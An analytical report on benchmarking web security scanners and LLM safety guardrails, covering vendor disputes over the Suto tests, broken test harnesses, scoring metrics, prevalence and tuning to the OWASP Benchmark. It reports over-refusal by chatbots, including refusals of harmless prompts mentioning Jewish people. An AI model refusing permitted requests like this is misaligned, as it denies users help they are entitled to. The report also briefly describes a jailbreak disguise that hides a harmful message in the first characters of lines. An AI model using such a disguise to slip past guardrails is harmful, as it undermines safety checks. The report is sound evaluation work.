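Suto tried to answer the critics in 2010. This time seven scanners ran on the demonstration sites that their vendors maintain, once with default settings and once "trained". SemiAccurate's *Web Security Scanners Evaluated* (2010), which reprints the first half of the report, explains that training meant showing a scanner all the pages and how to fill in the forms. Suto sought help from vendors and experienced users. Qualys, a hosted service, had no training option. The table sets the trained results,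 with percentages from Dark Reading's *Test*, beside the scores that Doupé and colleagues gave the same products on WackoPicko:

| Scanner | Flaws found after training (Suto) | Share of all flaws (Suto) | Points on WackoPicko |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTOSpider | 145 | 94% | 4 |
| Hailstorm | 96 | 62% | 6 |
| AppScan | 85 | 55% | 10 |
| Acunetix | 73 | 47% | 14 |
| Burp | 56 | 36% | 13 |
| WebInspect | 52 | 33% | 13 |
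| Qualys | 44 | 28.5% | Not tested |

The two rankings are almost the reverse of each other, with a rank correlation of −0.83 across the six scanners that appear in both. The studies tested different versions of the scanners, and NTOSpider had moved from version 3 to version 5. WackoPicko also has only sixteen flaws, and its scoring gives more points to tools that find flaws with less help. Still, a buyer who read only one study would have made nearly the opposite shortlist from a buyer who read only the other.

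Vendors responded within days, and their objections vary in quality. Acunetix's *Latest comparison report from Larry Suto* argued that Suto had never logged its scanner in, although his published method called for logging in during both runs if a site had a login. Suto recorded that Acunetix missed four script injection flaws on its own test site, on a page that only logged-in users can open. The company reran the scan and found them. The objection is convincing for these flaws, since no DAST tool can test a page it can't open. But Acunetix didn't publish a corrected total, and it would have needed 12 more finds to match AppScan.

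Burp's maker, Stuttard (2010), reran Burp on the same sites in *Comparing web application scanners*, making sure that it scanned every relevant request and changing nothing else. Burp found 95 flaws instead of 56, which would lift it from fifth place to third. Suto's trained run therefore seems not to have trained Burp fully. The new figure comes from the vendor, who could see Suto's list of flaws, but the change in set-up was so basic that any experienced Burp user could have made it.

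It would also have been worth the time by Suto's own measure, which counted 15 minutes of human work for each missed flaw. Finding 39 more flaws would save almost ten hours of that work, and Stuttard's rerun took about two hours.

Stuttard also objected to NTOSpider's lead. In a few cases, only NTOSpider found a flaw in a request with many parameters, and Suto counted each parameter separately even though they all behaved identically. Stuttard wrote that merging the duplicates would bring NTOSpider into line with the other leading products. This is the same counting problem that NIST had with repeated warnings, and is unrelated to set-up.

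Invicti's *Netsparker Detects More Web Vulnerabilities Than Other Scanners in Larry Suto Report* (2010) pointed out that one of the listed flaws was on a demonstration page that ran submitted code only if it exactly matched the test string that Acunetix's scanner sends. No other scanner could have found this flaw with any settings. Invicti included the page's code as evidence, but the problem affects only one of about 154 items.

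HP, which by then owned WebInspect, said that Suto's list included false positives and omitted real flaws that WebInspect had found. The part of HP's reply quoted in CGISecurity's *Larry Suto Web Application Security Scanner Comparison Report Inaccurate Vendors Say* (2010) gives no examples, and a comment below the article, apparently by Suto, complains that HP published no real findings. Examples would have helped HP's case, because WebInspect had missed about half of the flaws on HP's own demonstration site even after training.

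The data give less support to the general complaint that default runs are unfair. Suto reported only moderate gains from training for most tools, though Hailstorm rose from 39.6% to 62%. But Burp's rerun suggests that some of the trained runs were incomplete, in which case Suto underestimated the gains from training.

Setup errors seem to have affected the ranking more than the average miss rate. The seven scanners missed 49% of the flaws on average. Using Stuttard's figure for Burp lowers that average only to 45% but moves Burp up two places.

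### Tests that stop working

Shay Chen designed WAVSEP as a collection of separate flawed pages, and its 2014 edition scored crawling in its own test, according to Chen (2014), in *[Benchmark 2014] WAVSEP Vulnerability Scanner Benchmark 2013/2014*. This makes it easier to tell weak crawling from weak detection. Darknet's *WAVSEP* (2011) reported that the 2011 edition covered 12 commercial and 48 free scanners. The 2014 edition covered 63. Netsparker's *Web Vulnerability Scanners Comparison* lists six editions, the last from 2017/2018.

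The makers of ZAP, a free DAST tool, took over a copy of WAVSEP in 2025, after its code had gone unchanged for 12 years. When they updated the software it runs on, ZAP began missing a large number of SQL injection flaws. ZAP (2025) traced the problem to the test, because the flawed pages checked for a database error with a particular name and the new software used a different one. After a search-and-replace in WAVSEP's code, ZAP's results improved significantly.

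Many path traversal cases had failed too, because the updated web server blocked the attacks before they reached the flawed pages. The results table would have shown a miss even though the scanner had no flaw left to find.

In another case, the scanner disrupted the test. ZAP has a rule that looks for SQL injection by making the database pause. Switching it on lowered ZAP's overall SQL injection score, because the pauses slowed WAVSEP so much that unrelated tests failed. The team switched the rule off for the time being. That makes sense for this test, but a user who copied those settings for a website that can handle the pauses would lose a way of finding real flaws.

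A bad set-up can also affect static tools. In SATE 2009, CodeSonar issued eight buffer overrun warnings on one program, and six came from a mismatch between 64-bit and 32-bit settings. Some kinds of data take up eight bytes in a 64-bit program but four in a 32-bit one, so a scanner configured for the wrong size can report an overrun in a buffer that is large enough. Here the set-up produced warnings instead of misses, and a tester who judged only the warnings would have blamed CodeSonar's analysis.

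### What a guardrail gets to read

The software around a guardrail can also keep it from reading or answering the test properly. This software puts the test text into a template, adds a policy, may cut the text short, and then converts the guardrail's output into a verdict.

Richard Young, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, measured the effect of the template. Five guardrails each judged 1,445 prompts in seven formats: their own, four that belong to the other guardrails, one from Prompt Guard and a minimal generic one. The figures show accuracy, the share of all prompts that a guardrail classified correctly:

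| Guardrail | Own format | Generic format | Lowest of seven | Highest of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 85.8% | 85.9% | 85.8% | 86.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 81.1% | 81.8% | 81.1% | 82.3% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 63.2% | 48.6% | 48.6% | 69.3% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 60.4% | 58.2% | 54.3% | 61.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.2% | 59.3% | 59.1% | 62.4% |

No guardrail scored highest in its own format. This means little for Qwen3Guard and Granite Guardian, because their scores barely changed between formats. Differences of about one point may be noise, since accuracy in the study's main test, which also used a prompt specific to each model, differs from the own-format results by up to 0.8 points.

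ShieldGemma, however, ranks third of the five if every guardrail gets its own format, but last if they all get the generic one. A tester who uses a single format to treat the guardrails equally might therefore handicap one of them. The guardrails in first and second place stay the same for every possible choice of formats.

ShieldGemma got its best result with Prompt Guard's format, but this may be only because the format made it flag more prompts. About 65% of the prompts were harmful, so a guardrail that flagged everything would have had an accuracy of 65%. Recall and false positive rates for each format would show whether the format helped ShieldGemma tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

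Another problem was that between 13 and 21% of Nemotron's outputs in the format experiment could not be read as verdicts. Suppose a guardrail flags 60 of 100 harmful texts, passes 25 and returns something unreadable for 15. Its recall is 60% if unreadable outputs count as passes, 75% if they count as flags and 71% if the tester leaves them out. An operator has to make the same choice in live use, and a tester should treat unreadable outputs the way the operator's software will.

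In the main test, Nemotron also answered 13.6% of the prompts like a chatbot instead of classifying them. Young regards this as a new kind of jailbreak, but it could also have happened because the prompts around the test texts didn't match those Nemotron was trained on. Running the same texts through NVIDIA's own software would help distinguish these explanations.

A wider audit from September 2026 shows how large such errors can get. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) examined eight benchmarks that test language models, though not guardrails, on cybersecurity. One benchmark's software stopped each response at the first line break. The model Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the software cut it off before it reached an answer. Letting the model finish and removing the reasoning before scoring raised its score by 85.9 percentage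 points.

That fault affected one model out of ten. Different methods of extracting answers changed the scores of eight models, by a median of 1.3 points but by as much as 79.7. The error is usually small but occasionally ruins a model's result, just as a missing password hardly affects a scanner's results unless half the flaws are behind a login. Guardrails that reason before they label, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, could have the same fault. Young limited each guardrail's output to 128 tokens (words or parts of words), which is enough for a label but could cut off a chain of reasoning.

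Limits on input length come closest to the DAST tool's unvisited page. If reach is the share of harmful cases in which the harmful part gets to the tool, then

$$\text{recall} = \text{reach} \times \text{recall on the cases reached}$$

Suppose a guardrail reads only the first 500 words of each 2,000-word document, and the harmful instruction is equally likely to be anywhere in the document. The guardrail's reach is about 25%, so if it recognises 80% of the instructions it reads, its recall is about 20%. Splitting each document into four parts and checking them all would raise recall to roughly 80%. But with an independent 5% false positive rate per part, about 19% of harmless documents would trigger an alarm.

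Conversation history can be lost in a similar way. A guardrail that receives only the message "And how much of the second one?" can't distinguish a question about flour from one about poison. An output guardrail has the same problem if it receives a chatbot's reply without the question. What a score means also depends on whether the guardrail is checking prompts or replies. In the Bengali study, Llama Guard 4 flagged far fewer replies than prompts, but many of those replies may have been harmless.

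A guardrail that expects a policy from its operator is at a disadvantage when that policy is missing or vague. The original Llama Guard performed better with a fuller version of OpenAI's policy than with a shorter one, even though it received every text in both runs. The shorter version left out information that the people who labeled the texts had.

Poor results in a language that a guardrail's developer doesn't support are harder to classify as a set-up problem. They reveal a gap in coverage, which matters to an operator whose users write in that language, but they are little guide to the guardrail's performance elsewhere. The scanner Netsparker had a similar gap. Invicti had designed its SQL injection checks for other databases, and it missed flaws on sites that used Microsoft Access. All of Young's prompts were single messages in English, so the format experiment can't show whether the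 best format for English is also the best for other languages or for long conversations.

### What default and tuned runs measure

A default run measures what customers get if they install a tool and leave its settings alone, including any compromises in the defaults. Hailstorm's default "turbo" mode, for example, may explain why the scanner never attacked WackoPicko's guestbook in the first run. In CGISecurity's article, a former employee of WebInspect's original maker called default runs a terrible way to compare scanners because each website needs expert adjustments. A commenter who appears to be Suto replied that the report had reached much the same conclusion, and that some vendors disliked hearing it because they wanted customers to think their scanners were easy to use.

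Vendors who advertise a tool as easy to use have little reason to object to a test that uses the default settings. Burp's maker had a better reason to object, because Burp is for people who test websites by hand, and guiding it is part of normal use.

A run tuned by an independent tester measures what a skilled customer could achieve with similar effort. Suto, however, thought that training was impractical for sites with more than 50 to 100 links. In a review that CGISecurity (2007) quotes, the scanners could handle an application with dynamically loaded pages only when the reviewers led them through it by hand, which the reviewers objected defeats much of the purpose of an automatic crawler.

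Vendor-tuned runs come closer to the best result a tool can achieve on a particular test, and the vendor may already know the answers. Burp, for example, found 56 flaws in Suto's trained run and 95 in the vendor's. After studying the misses, Stuttard improved Burp's scanning engine, which then found another 16 in the same applications. The product did improve, but a buyer can't tell from those 16 how many more flaws the new version would find on other websites.

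ZAP's maintainers now control both the scanner and their copy of WAVSEP. They publish a total score of 96%, which leaves out tests they know are broken, and warn readers not to rely on it yet.

A guardrail's default run uses the developer's own template, policy and threshold, so it favours a guardrail whose default policy happens to match the test's labels. In a tuned run, the tester can give every guardrail the operator's policy, the same number of examples and the same time for adjustments, using texts that are not in the test. Publishing both results would also show buyers how much the adjustments matter. On Suto's figures, a company that chose Hailstorm because it found 62% of the flaws after training, but had nobody to train it, would have found about 40%.

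## Thresholds, rare harms and rankings

Two testers who agree on the set-up and the correct answers can still name different winners if they score the same outputs differently. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, ran 14 guardrails on 79,331 prompts, 54.7% of them harmful. With its "controversial" label counted as unsafe, Qwen3Guard came first on recall (84.0%) and eleventh on precision (68.8%). Counting that label as safe moves it to tenth on recall (46.8%) and first on precision (89.1%).

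### Which score picks which winner

The table shows both versions of Qwen3Guard, four of its competitors and a hypothetical guardrail that flags everything. Youden's index is recall minus the false positive rate. The last two columns are calculated from the published recall, precision and share of harmful prompts.

| Guardrail | Recall | Precision | F1 | False positive rate | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
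| Qwen3Guard, "controversial" as unsafe | 84.0% | 68.8% | 0.76 | 46% | 0.38 |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 77.3% | 74.9% | 0.76 | 31% | 0.46 |
| PoliteGuard | 58.7% | 56.9% | 0.58 | 54% | 0.05 |
| Qwen3Guard, "controversial" as safe | 46.8% | 89.1% | 0.61 | 7% | 0.40 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 45.5% | 82.2% | 0.59 | 12% | 0.34 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 24.9% | 80.7% | 0.38 | 7% | 0.18 |
| Flags everything | 100% | 54.7% | 0.71 | 100% | 0 |

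Nemotron has the highest Youden's index of the 14 and, by a narrow margin, the highest F1. Its lead on Youden's index is uncertain, because a chart in the same paper implies that its false positive rate is 39%, not 31%. At 39%, its index would be no higher than Qwen3Guard's.

Harsh and colleagues treat recall as the main measure because they consider a missed harmful text worse than a false alarm. But the guardrail that flags everything beats all 14 on recall. It also beats eight of them on F1, because more than half the prompts are harmful and F1 doesn't count the harmless texts that a tool correctly passes.

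F1 can also hide large differences between tools. ShieldGemma and PoliteGuard, a small model from Intel, have almost the same F1, but PoliteGuard flags more than half of the harmless prompts, while ShieldGemma flags about an eighth. Delaitre and colleagues kept recall and precision separate in SATE VI for this reason.

The answer key can change the winner as well. Most of the prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection in which each text has toxicity scores between 0 and 1 from Google's Perspective API. The testers labelled a text harmful if its highest score exceeded 0.5, then tried other cut-offs. These are the F1 scores of the five guardrails with the highest recall:

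| Guardrail | Cut-off 0.3 (90.6% harmful) | Cut-off 0.5 (54.7% harmful) | Cut-off 0.7 (24.5% harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.819 | 0.756 | 0.494 |
| Nemotron Safety | 0.756 | 0.761 | 0.525 |
| WildGuard | 0.739 | 0.734 | 0.531 |
| MD-Judge | 0.715 | 0.720 | 0.543 |
| Granite Guardian | 0.692 | 0.726 | 0.553 |

The order at a cut-off of 0.7 is the reverse of the order at 0.3, although every guardrail's verdicts are the same at both. With a higher cut-off, fewer texts count as harmful, so more of the flags become false alarms. This hurts the guardrails that flag the most. Harsh and colleagues describe the rankings as stable across cut-offs, which is true of recall but not of F1.

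### Youden's index and the discrimination rate

Youden's index comes from medical testing. OWASP's *Benchmark* page explains that the project scores scanners with essentially the same measure, on a scale up to 100. A scanner that flags 98% of the flawed cases and 5% of the sound ones has an index of 0.98 − 0.05 = 0.93 and a score of 93.

OWASP also plots each tool on a chart, with the false positive rate along the bottom and recall up the side. A tool that flags everything is in the top right corner, one that flags nothing is in the bottom left, and one that flags at random half the time is midway between them. All three are on the diagonal. Youden's index is a tool's height above that diagonal, so all three score zero, whereas random flagging scores above zero on F1.

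The index can even be negative. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, had four chatbots answer 8,877 risky Chinese prompts, each disguised in one of 21 ways. Seven guardrails then judged the replies, about 20% of which were harmful:

| Guardrail | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 63.5% | 12.4% | 82.7% | 0.51 |
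| Qwen3Guard, middle label as unsafe | 60.2% | 14.9% | 80.1% | 0.45 |
| MD-Judge | 46.8% | 7.7% | 83.1% | 0.39 |
| Qwen3Guard, middle label as safe | 45.4% | 6.8% | 83.6% | 0.39 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 43.1% | 8.1% | 82.1% | 0.35 |
| NeMo Guard | 25.7% | 5.7% | 80.7% | 0.20 |
| WildGuard | 23.1% | 3.1% | 82.1% | 0.20 |
| PolyGuard | 43.5% | 68.9% | 33.6% | −0.25 |

PolyGuard flagged a larger share of the harmless replies than of the harmful ones. Reversing all its verdicts would have improved its score, which is a reason to check the set-up before attributing the result to the model. On three kinds of role-play prompt, it flagged at least 98% of the harmless replies. It may have been reacting to the risky request, though the published figures can't confirm this.

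Accuracy barely separates the other six guardrails. Four-fifths of the replies were harmless, so a guardrail that passed every reply would score about 80%, less than four percentage points behind the best.

SATE's discrimination rate, which credits a tool only if it flags the flawed version of some code and not the fixed one, is a close relative of Youden's index. Suppose a test has *n* such pairs. The tool flags only the flawed version in *a* of them and only the fixed version in *c* of them. Pairs in which it flags both versions raise recall and the false positive rate equally, so they cancel out of Youden's index:

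$$\text{Youden's index} = \frac{a - c}{n} \qquad \text{Discrimination rate} = \frac{a}{n}$$

A tool that flips a coin for each version would, on average, flag only the flawed one in 25% of the pairs. That would be its discrimination rate, while its Youden's index would be about 0. A low discrimination rate is therefore weak evidence of skill unless the tester also reports how often the tool flagged only the fixed version.

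The discrimination rate is still useful because it reveals when a tool reacts to the code around a flaw rather than the flaw itself. On the 165 known Java vulnerabilities, SpotBugs had a recall of 10% but a discrimination rate below 1%, because it repeated nearly all its correct warnings on the fixed code. Contrasting prompts like those in XSTest allow a similar check on guardrails.

### When one request in a thousand is harmful

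Youden's index does not depend on how common harmful texts are, which makes results from different tests easier to compare but leaves out information an operator needs. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful. Guardrail A has 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate. Guardrail B has 75% recall and a 0.2% false positive rate.

| | Guardrail A | Guardrail B |
|---|---|---|
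| Harmful requests blocked | 900 | 750 |
| Harmful requests missed | 100 | 250 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 19,980 | 1,998 |
| Youden's index | 0.88 | 0.748 |
| Precision | 4% | 27% |
| F1 | 0.08 | 0.40 |

A has a clearly higher Youden's index, but B has clearly higher precision and F1. A catches 150 more harmful requests than B but also wrongly blocks 17,982 more harmless ones, or about 120 for each extra catch. Accuracy doesn't help in choosing between them either, because a guardrail that blocked nothing would classify 99.9% of the requests correctly, compared with 99.8% for B and 98.0% for A.

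Precision depends on prevalence (*π*), recall (*R*) and the false positive rate (*F*):

$$\text{precision} = \frac{R\pi}{R\pi + F(1-\pi)}$$

Now suppose that half of the million requests are harmful, as in many public tests, and that the guardrails' error rates stay the same. A blocks 450,000 harmful requests and 10,000 harmless ones, so its precision is 98%, compared with 99.7% for B. A now has the higher F1 as well, 0.94 to 0.86. For each extra harmful request it catches, A makes 0.12 extra false blocks instead of 120.

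A has the higher F1 once more than about 8% of the requests are harmful. The share of harmful prompts in the 14-guardrail test was well above that, as it is in any test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts. An operator whose users rarely send anything harmful can't use an F1 score from such a test. The operator could use the test's recall and false positive rate to recalculate precision for its own traffic, provided that its texts are about as hard to classify as those in the test.

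Scanner tests on artificial programs, with their equal numbers of flawed and sound cases, have the same problem.

### Comparing guardrails at the same false positive rate

So far A and B have each run at a single operating point. If they return scores, an operator can change their thresholds. Lowering the threshold makes a guardrail flag more texts, which moves it up and to the right on OWASP's chart. All its possible positions together form its receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

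A's win on Youden's index doesn't show that A recognises harm better than B, since B may simply have a stricter threshold. To see how much this could matter, suppose that each guardrail's scores, on a suitable scale, form two bell curves of equal width, one for harmless texts and one for harmful ones. The published operating points then determine the rest of each ROC curve:

| False positive rate | Recall of A | Recall of B |
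|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 68% (estimated) | 75% |
| 2% | 90% | 93% (estimated) |

Under this assumption, B is the better detector at both false positive rates. It would also have the higher Youden's index, 0.92 to 0.90, if each guardrail ran at its best threshold. Real scores rarely follow such neat curves, so a tester should measure recall at the same false positive rate instead of estimating it.

Testing a guardrail at even two settings can correct a ranking. With its "controversial" label counted as safe, Qwen3Guard had higher recall and a lower false positive rate than ShieldGemma, Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard in the 14-guardrail test. That test gave an operator who wanted few false alarms no reason to choose any of those three. The ranking by recall used Qwen3Guard's more aggressive setting and showed only that it caught more. In the Chinese test, YuFeng-XGuard beat Qwen3Guard's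 more aggressive setting on both measures.

For guardrails that follow a written policy, the policy is another setting, and changing it can move a guardrail along its curve or onto a different one. In the Bengali study, gpt-oss-safeguard flagged about four times as many replies as Llama Guard 4, but in the 14-guardrail test it caught fewer harmful prompts than Llama Guard 4. The two tests used very different texts and probably very different instructions, so neither result shows that gpt-oss-safeguard is inherently strict or lenient.

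People often pick the threshold with the highest Youden's index. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) did this for three toxicity classifiers they had trained from the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They also tried a much lower threshold, the lowest score that still gave perfect recall on their evaluation texts. They then built a statistical model of the region that harmful text occupies in each classifier's internal representations, and calculated how much of that region would score above the threshold.

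For BERT, this share was 55% at the Youden threshold and 100% at the lower one. It stayed at about 90% for GPT-2 and 80% for Llama. At the Youden threshold, BERT therefore had little margin for unfamiliar wording, even though its ordinary test scores looked good. But a threshold of zero would also give 100%, so BERT's gain is hard to judge without the false positive rate at the lower threshold.

Kezins and colleagues had only 100 harmless texts in their data, so a single false alarm changes the false positive rate by one percentage point. A guardrail with no false alarms could still have a true rate of up to about 3%. This sample is too small to distinguish guardrail A from guardrail B. With 10,000 harmless texts, A would produce about 200 false alarms and B about 20.

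An operator who reads the scores directly also needs them to be calibrated. For example, about 80% of the texts that score 0.8 should be harmful. Calibration depends on prevalence, the share of all texts that are harmful. If a guardrail is well calibrated on a test where half the texts are harmful, a score of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4 to 1. If nothing changes except the prevalence, which falls to one in 1,000, those odds shrink by a factor of 999, to about 0.004 to 1, and only about 0.4% of the texts with that score are harmful. The ROC curve stays the same, so a guardrail can rank texts well even when its scores are badly misleading as probabilities.

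### Rankings that changed in SATE V and SATE VI

Scanner testers had already seen that a reasonable-sounding score can produce an odd winner. In SATE V, Tool K led its track on "useful precision", which gave credit for warnings about problems that were not security flaws. Analysts rated none of its sampled warnings as a security problem. Tool K may have been an excellent choice for a team that wanted more reliable code, but its first place could have misled a buyer looking for a security scanner.

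In SATE VI, the order of the tools depended on the material. Tool C appears to have led on two C programs, Wireshark and SQLite, but not on the third C test set. Even within Wireshark, where Tool C led on the existing bugs and Tool F on the injected ones, the overall winner depended on the mix:

| | Existing bugs (49) | Injected bugs (26) | All bugs (75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool C | 9 | 8 | 17 |
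| Tool F | 1 | 11 | 12 |

The counts follow from the rounded percentages NIST published. Tool C beat Tool F overall because about two-thirds of the bugs were existing ones. With the same success rates, Tool F would have come out ahead if more than about 59% of the bugs had been injected. NIST could not know which mix was right for a given user. Tool F's lead on the injected bugs was also only three bugs.

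Delaitre and colleagues warn against using SATE's results to rate or choose tools, and advise users to try tools on their own code. Their warning is reasonable, since a different selection of programs might have produced a different ranking. But the results still give evidence of particular weaknesses. Tool F found only one of the 49 existing bugs, which is hard to explain by bad luck alone if its 42% recall on the injected bugs was typical.

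The mix of cases matters just as much for guardrails. Two of the 21 disguises in the Chinese test hid the harmful message in the first characters of successive lines. They produced almost a quarter of the harmful replies, and no guardrail caught more than about 26% of the replies from either one. YuFeng-XGuard's recall was 63.5%, but it would have been between 77 and 84% without those two disguises. The average would be too low an estimate of recall for an operator whose users never write this way, and might be too high for one facing determined attackers.

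### Tests of wrongly blocked requests

We can learn little about ordinary users from the false positive rates in these guardrail tests. All the harmless replies in the Chinese test were answers to risky prompts, as Yang and colleagues note, so the test can't show how often a guardrail would interrupt a normal conversation. Harsh and colleagues took all their harmless texts from RealToxicityPrompts. Many of these texts fell just below the toxicity cut-off, which may be why several guardrails flagged more than a quarter of the harmless texts.

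Tests of over-blocking use harmless requests on purpose. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, ran 21 language models, without separate guardrails, on several such collections. For Llama 3 8B, the share of harmless prompts that it refused depended strongly on the collection:

| Collection | Harmless material | Refused by Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench | Borderline prompts that look dangerous | 11.1% |
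| XSTest | Safe prompts matched with unsafe ones | 4.2% |
| BOLD | Prompts based on Wikipedia | 2.8% |

None of these figures is the model's false positive rate on real traffic, but a tester could estimate that rate by weighting the result for each type of request by its share of harmless traffic. Suppose a guardrail flags 11% of borderline harmless requests and 0.1% of all other harmless ones, and borderline requests make up 2% of harmless traffic. The overall rate is 0.02 × 0.11 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 0.3%. More than two-thirds of the false positives would come from borderline requests, and a test without such requests would miss them.

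Over-blocking can also fall on particular groups. On another collection, Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of the harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. One of the models refused a user who had only written about being proud to be Jewish. An average over all harmless requests can hide this because such prompts are a small part of the total.

It might seem that a model has to refuse more harmless requests in order to comply with fewer harmful ones. That is true when someone moves the threshold of a single guardrail, but it need not hold between models:

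| Model on OR-Bench | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts with an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Qwen did better than both Llama and Airavata on both measures. Across the 21 models, the correlation between the two error rates was −0.03. With so few models, a moderate correlation in either direction is still possible, but the table shows that frequent refusals don't guarantee safety. Al Hasan and Biswas found that their two AI judges gave similar rates for over-refusal but quite different rates for harmful answers, so the right-hand column is less certain.

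These results are for chatbots, whose refusals come from their own training. A guardrail could make the balance worse by adding its false blocks to the chatbot's own false refusals, and a test of the guardrail alone would not show the total.

### When a single score is defensible

If one tool has higher recall and a lower false positive rate than another on suitable material, the choice between them needs no combined score. Otherwise, somebody has to decide how many false blocks are worth accepting to stop one more harmful text. For guardrails A and B, A is the better choice if a missed harmful request costs more than *k* times as much as a false block, where

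$$k = \frac{F_A - F_B}{R_A - R_B} \times \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} = \frac{0.018}{0.15} \times 999 \approx 120$$

An operator who wants to stop instructions for making weapons might accept 120 false blocks for each extra catch, but one who wants to stop mild insults probably would not. The acceptable number also depends on what happens after a flag. If the operator only logs the request or sends it to a slower second check, a false flag does much less harm than a refusal would.

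Youden's index gives equal weight to a percentage point of recall and a percentage point of false positive rate. One missed harmful request therefore counts as much as 999 false blocks when one request in 1,000 is harmful, and as much as one false block when half are. The index is a reasonable summary of how well a tool separates the cases in an artificial test, but it is a reasonable basis for a purchase only if the buyer agrees with these weights.

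The case for putting recall first has a similar weakness. When traffic has 999 harmless requests for each harmful one, a small rise in the false positive rate can outweigh a large gain in recall, even though Harsh and colleagues are surely right that missing a harmful text is often worse than blocking a harmless one. If each miss were 100 times as bad as a false block, B would still be the better choice in the example.

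A single score is easier to defend when the operator has a fixed limit on flagged requests. Suppose its reviewers can check 3,000 flags per million requests. Guardrail B would send them 2,748 and guardrail A 20,880, so A would need a much stricter threshold. The operator can then score each guardrail by its recall with no more than 3,000 flags. Under the bell-curve assumption, B would catch about 76% of the harmful requests within that limit and A about 69%.

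## Tuning tools to public tests

A recall or false positive rate from one test predicts results on other material only if nobody has fitted the tool to that test. The OWASP Benchmark is the clearest example of this problem among tests of code scanners, because OWASP published the answers with the test and some developers have described how they used them.

### What the OWASP Benchmark contains

The first version, from April 2015, had 20,983 cases. OWASP cut this to 2,740 by version 1.2, in June 2016, so that DAST tools could scan the whole test without running out of memory. Each case is a servlet, a small Java program that answers web requests, and contains either one real flaw or one decoy. Three of the eleven types, SQL injection, weak random numbers and cross-site scripting, make up 53% of the cases.

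The team took its cases from patterns in real applications but made most of them much simpler. In the first case, the program reads a cookie called "foo" and puts its value straight into a search of a user directory. A spreadsheet included with the test lists every case's name, its type and whether the flaw is real.

Many decoys bring in untrusted data and then replace it with a fixed value before it can do damage. Simplified, one might look like this:

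```
value = request.getParameter("id")
if 7 * 18 + 106 > 200:
    value = "fixed text"
query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE id = '" + value + "'"
database.execute(query)
```

The sum is 232, so the condition always holds and the visitor's input never reaches the database. A scanner that ignores the condition issues a false warning, which its developers could fix in three ways. They could make the scanner calculate the sum, which would help with any program that has such a condition. They could add a rule that treats any query after a comparison of fixed numbers as safe. That rule works for decoys from this template, but it would miss a real flaw if the sum were 132. Or they could have the scanner recognise the case by name and look up the answer.

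All three changes earn the same credit on the decoy, so the score can't distinguish real improvement from pattern matching or special-casing. Other tests can:

| Change to the scanner | Same cases, renamed | Same flaws, new code structure | Known flaws and patches in real programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates the sum | Score holds | Score mostly holds | Results may improve |
| Recognises the pattern | Score holds | Score falls | Little change |
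| Looks up the answer | Score falls | Score falls | No change |

*RealVuln* (2026) likewise criticises both the OWASP Benchmark and Juliet for letting pattern-matching tools score well.

### How the scores rose

OWASP's score is recall minus the false positive rate, in percentage points. The table combines figures from the security consultancy Secodis, from SonarSource's *Takeaways from building a SAST product* (2019) and a user's comment below it, and from Vicente and Engel (2024), in *Datadog Code Security achieves 100 percent accuracy in OWASP Benchmark*:

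| Tool | Score | Who ran it, and on what |
|---|---|---|
| FindBugs security plugin 1.4.0 | 11.65 | OWASP |
| FindBugs security plugin 1.4.6 | 39.1 | OWASP |
| Average commercial tool | 23 | OWASP |
| SonarQube, 2016 version | 33 | OWASP |
| SonarQube, 2019 version | 84 | Its maker, on 1,200 selected cases |
| SonarQube, 2023 version | 46 | A user |
| Datadog Code Security, 2024 | 100 | Its maker |

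Secodis concludes that the FindBugs plugin's developers tuned it against the test. They probably used the public cases to find its mistakes, but a rising score fits all three kinds of change. Later results point towards pattern matching. In the comparison of seven Java scanners, the plugin (by then running on SpotBugs, FindBugs's successor) did well on the OWASP Benchmark but repeated nearly all its correct warnings on patched programs. The plugin may have worked that way before the Benchmark existed, though, so this doesn't show that tuning was the cause.

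SonarSource's account gives better evidence, because it describes what the developers changed. Their new engine first found 27% of the flaws among the 1,572 injection cases and flagged 21% of the decoys, for a score of 6. They then made it follow values through arrays, collections and object fields, and added sources, sinks and cleaning functions. After that, it found 74% of the flaws and flagged 30% of the decoys, for a score of 44. These changes should help with any Java program, so tuning to a public test can also make a product better.

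The rise from 44 to 84 came at least partly from leaving out 372 cases whose answers SonarSource disputed. These included decoys like the one above, because the company thinks a scanner should warn about a flaw even in a branch that never runs. It also rejected 78% of the path traversal cases, which count creating a file object as a flaw even if the program never reads or writes the file. The objections are reasonable, but a company that drops cases after seeing its own results on them can't compare its score with anyone else's. The user who got 46 in 2023 ran a newer version of SonarQube on the full test. The same user got close to 0 with OWASP's official script, which no longer read SonarQube's output properly.

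Changing a scanner's settings can raise its score without any change to the scanner itself. Checkmarx warns about flaws in unreachable code by default, and OWASP's page includes instructions for switching this off for the Benchmark. Another scanner, Kiuwan, includes a ready-made configuration for the test. Neither amounts to looking up answers, but customers who keep the normal settings will not be running the scanner with the settings that produced the published score. OWASP therefore asks anyone who publishes a result to list every change to the rules and settings.

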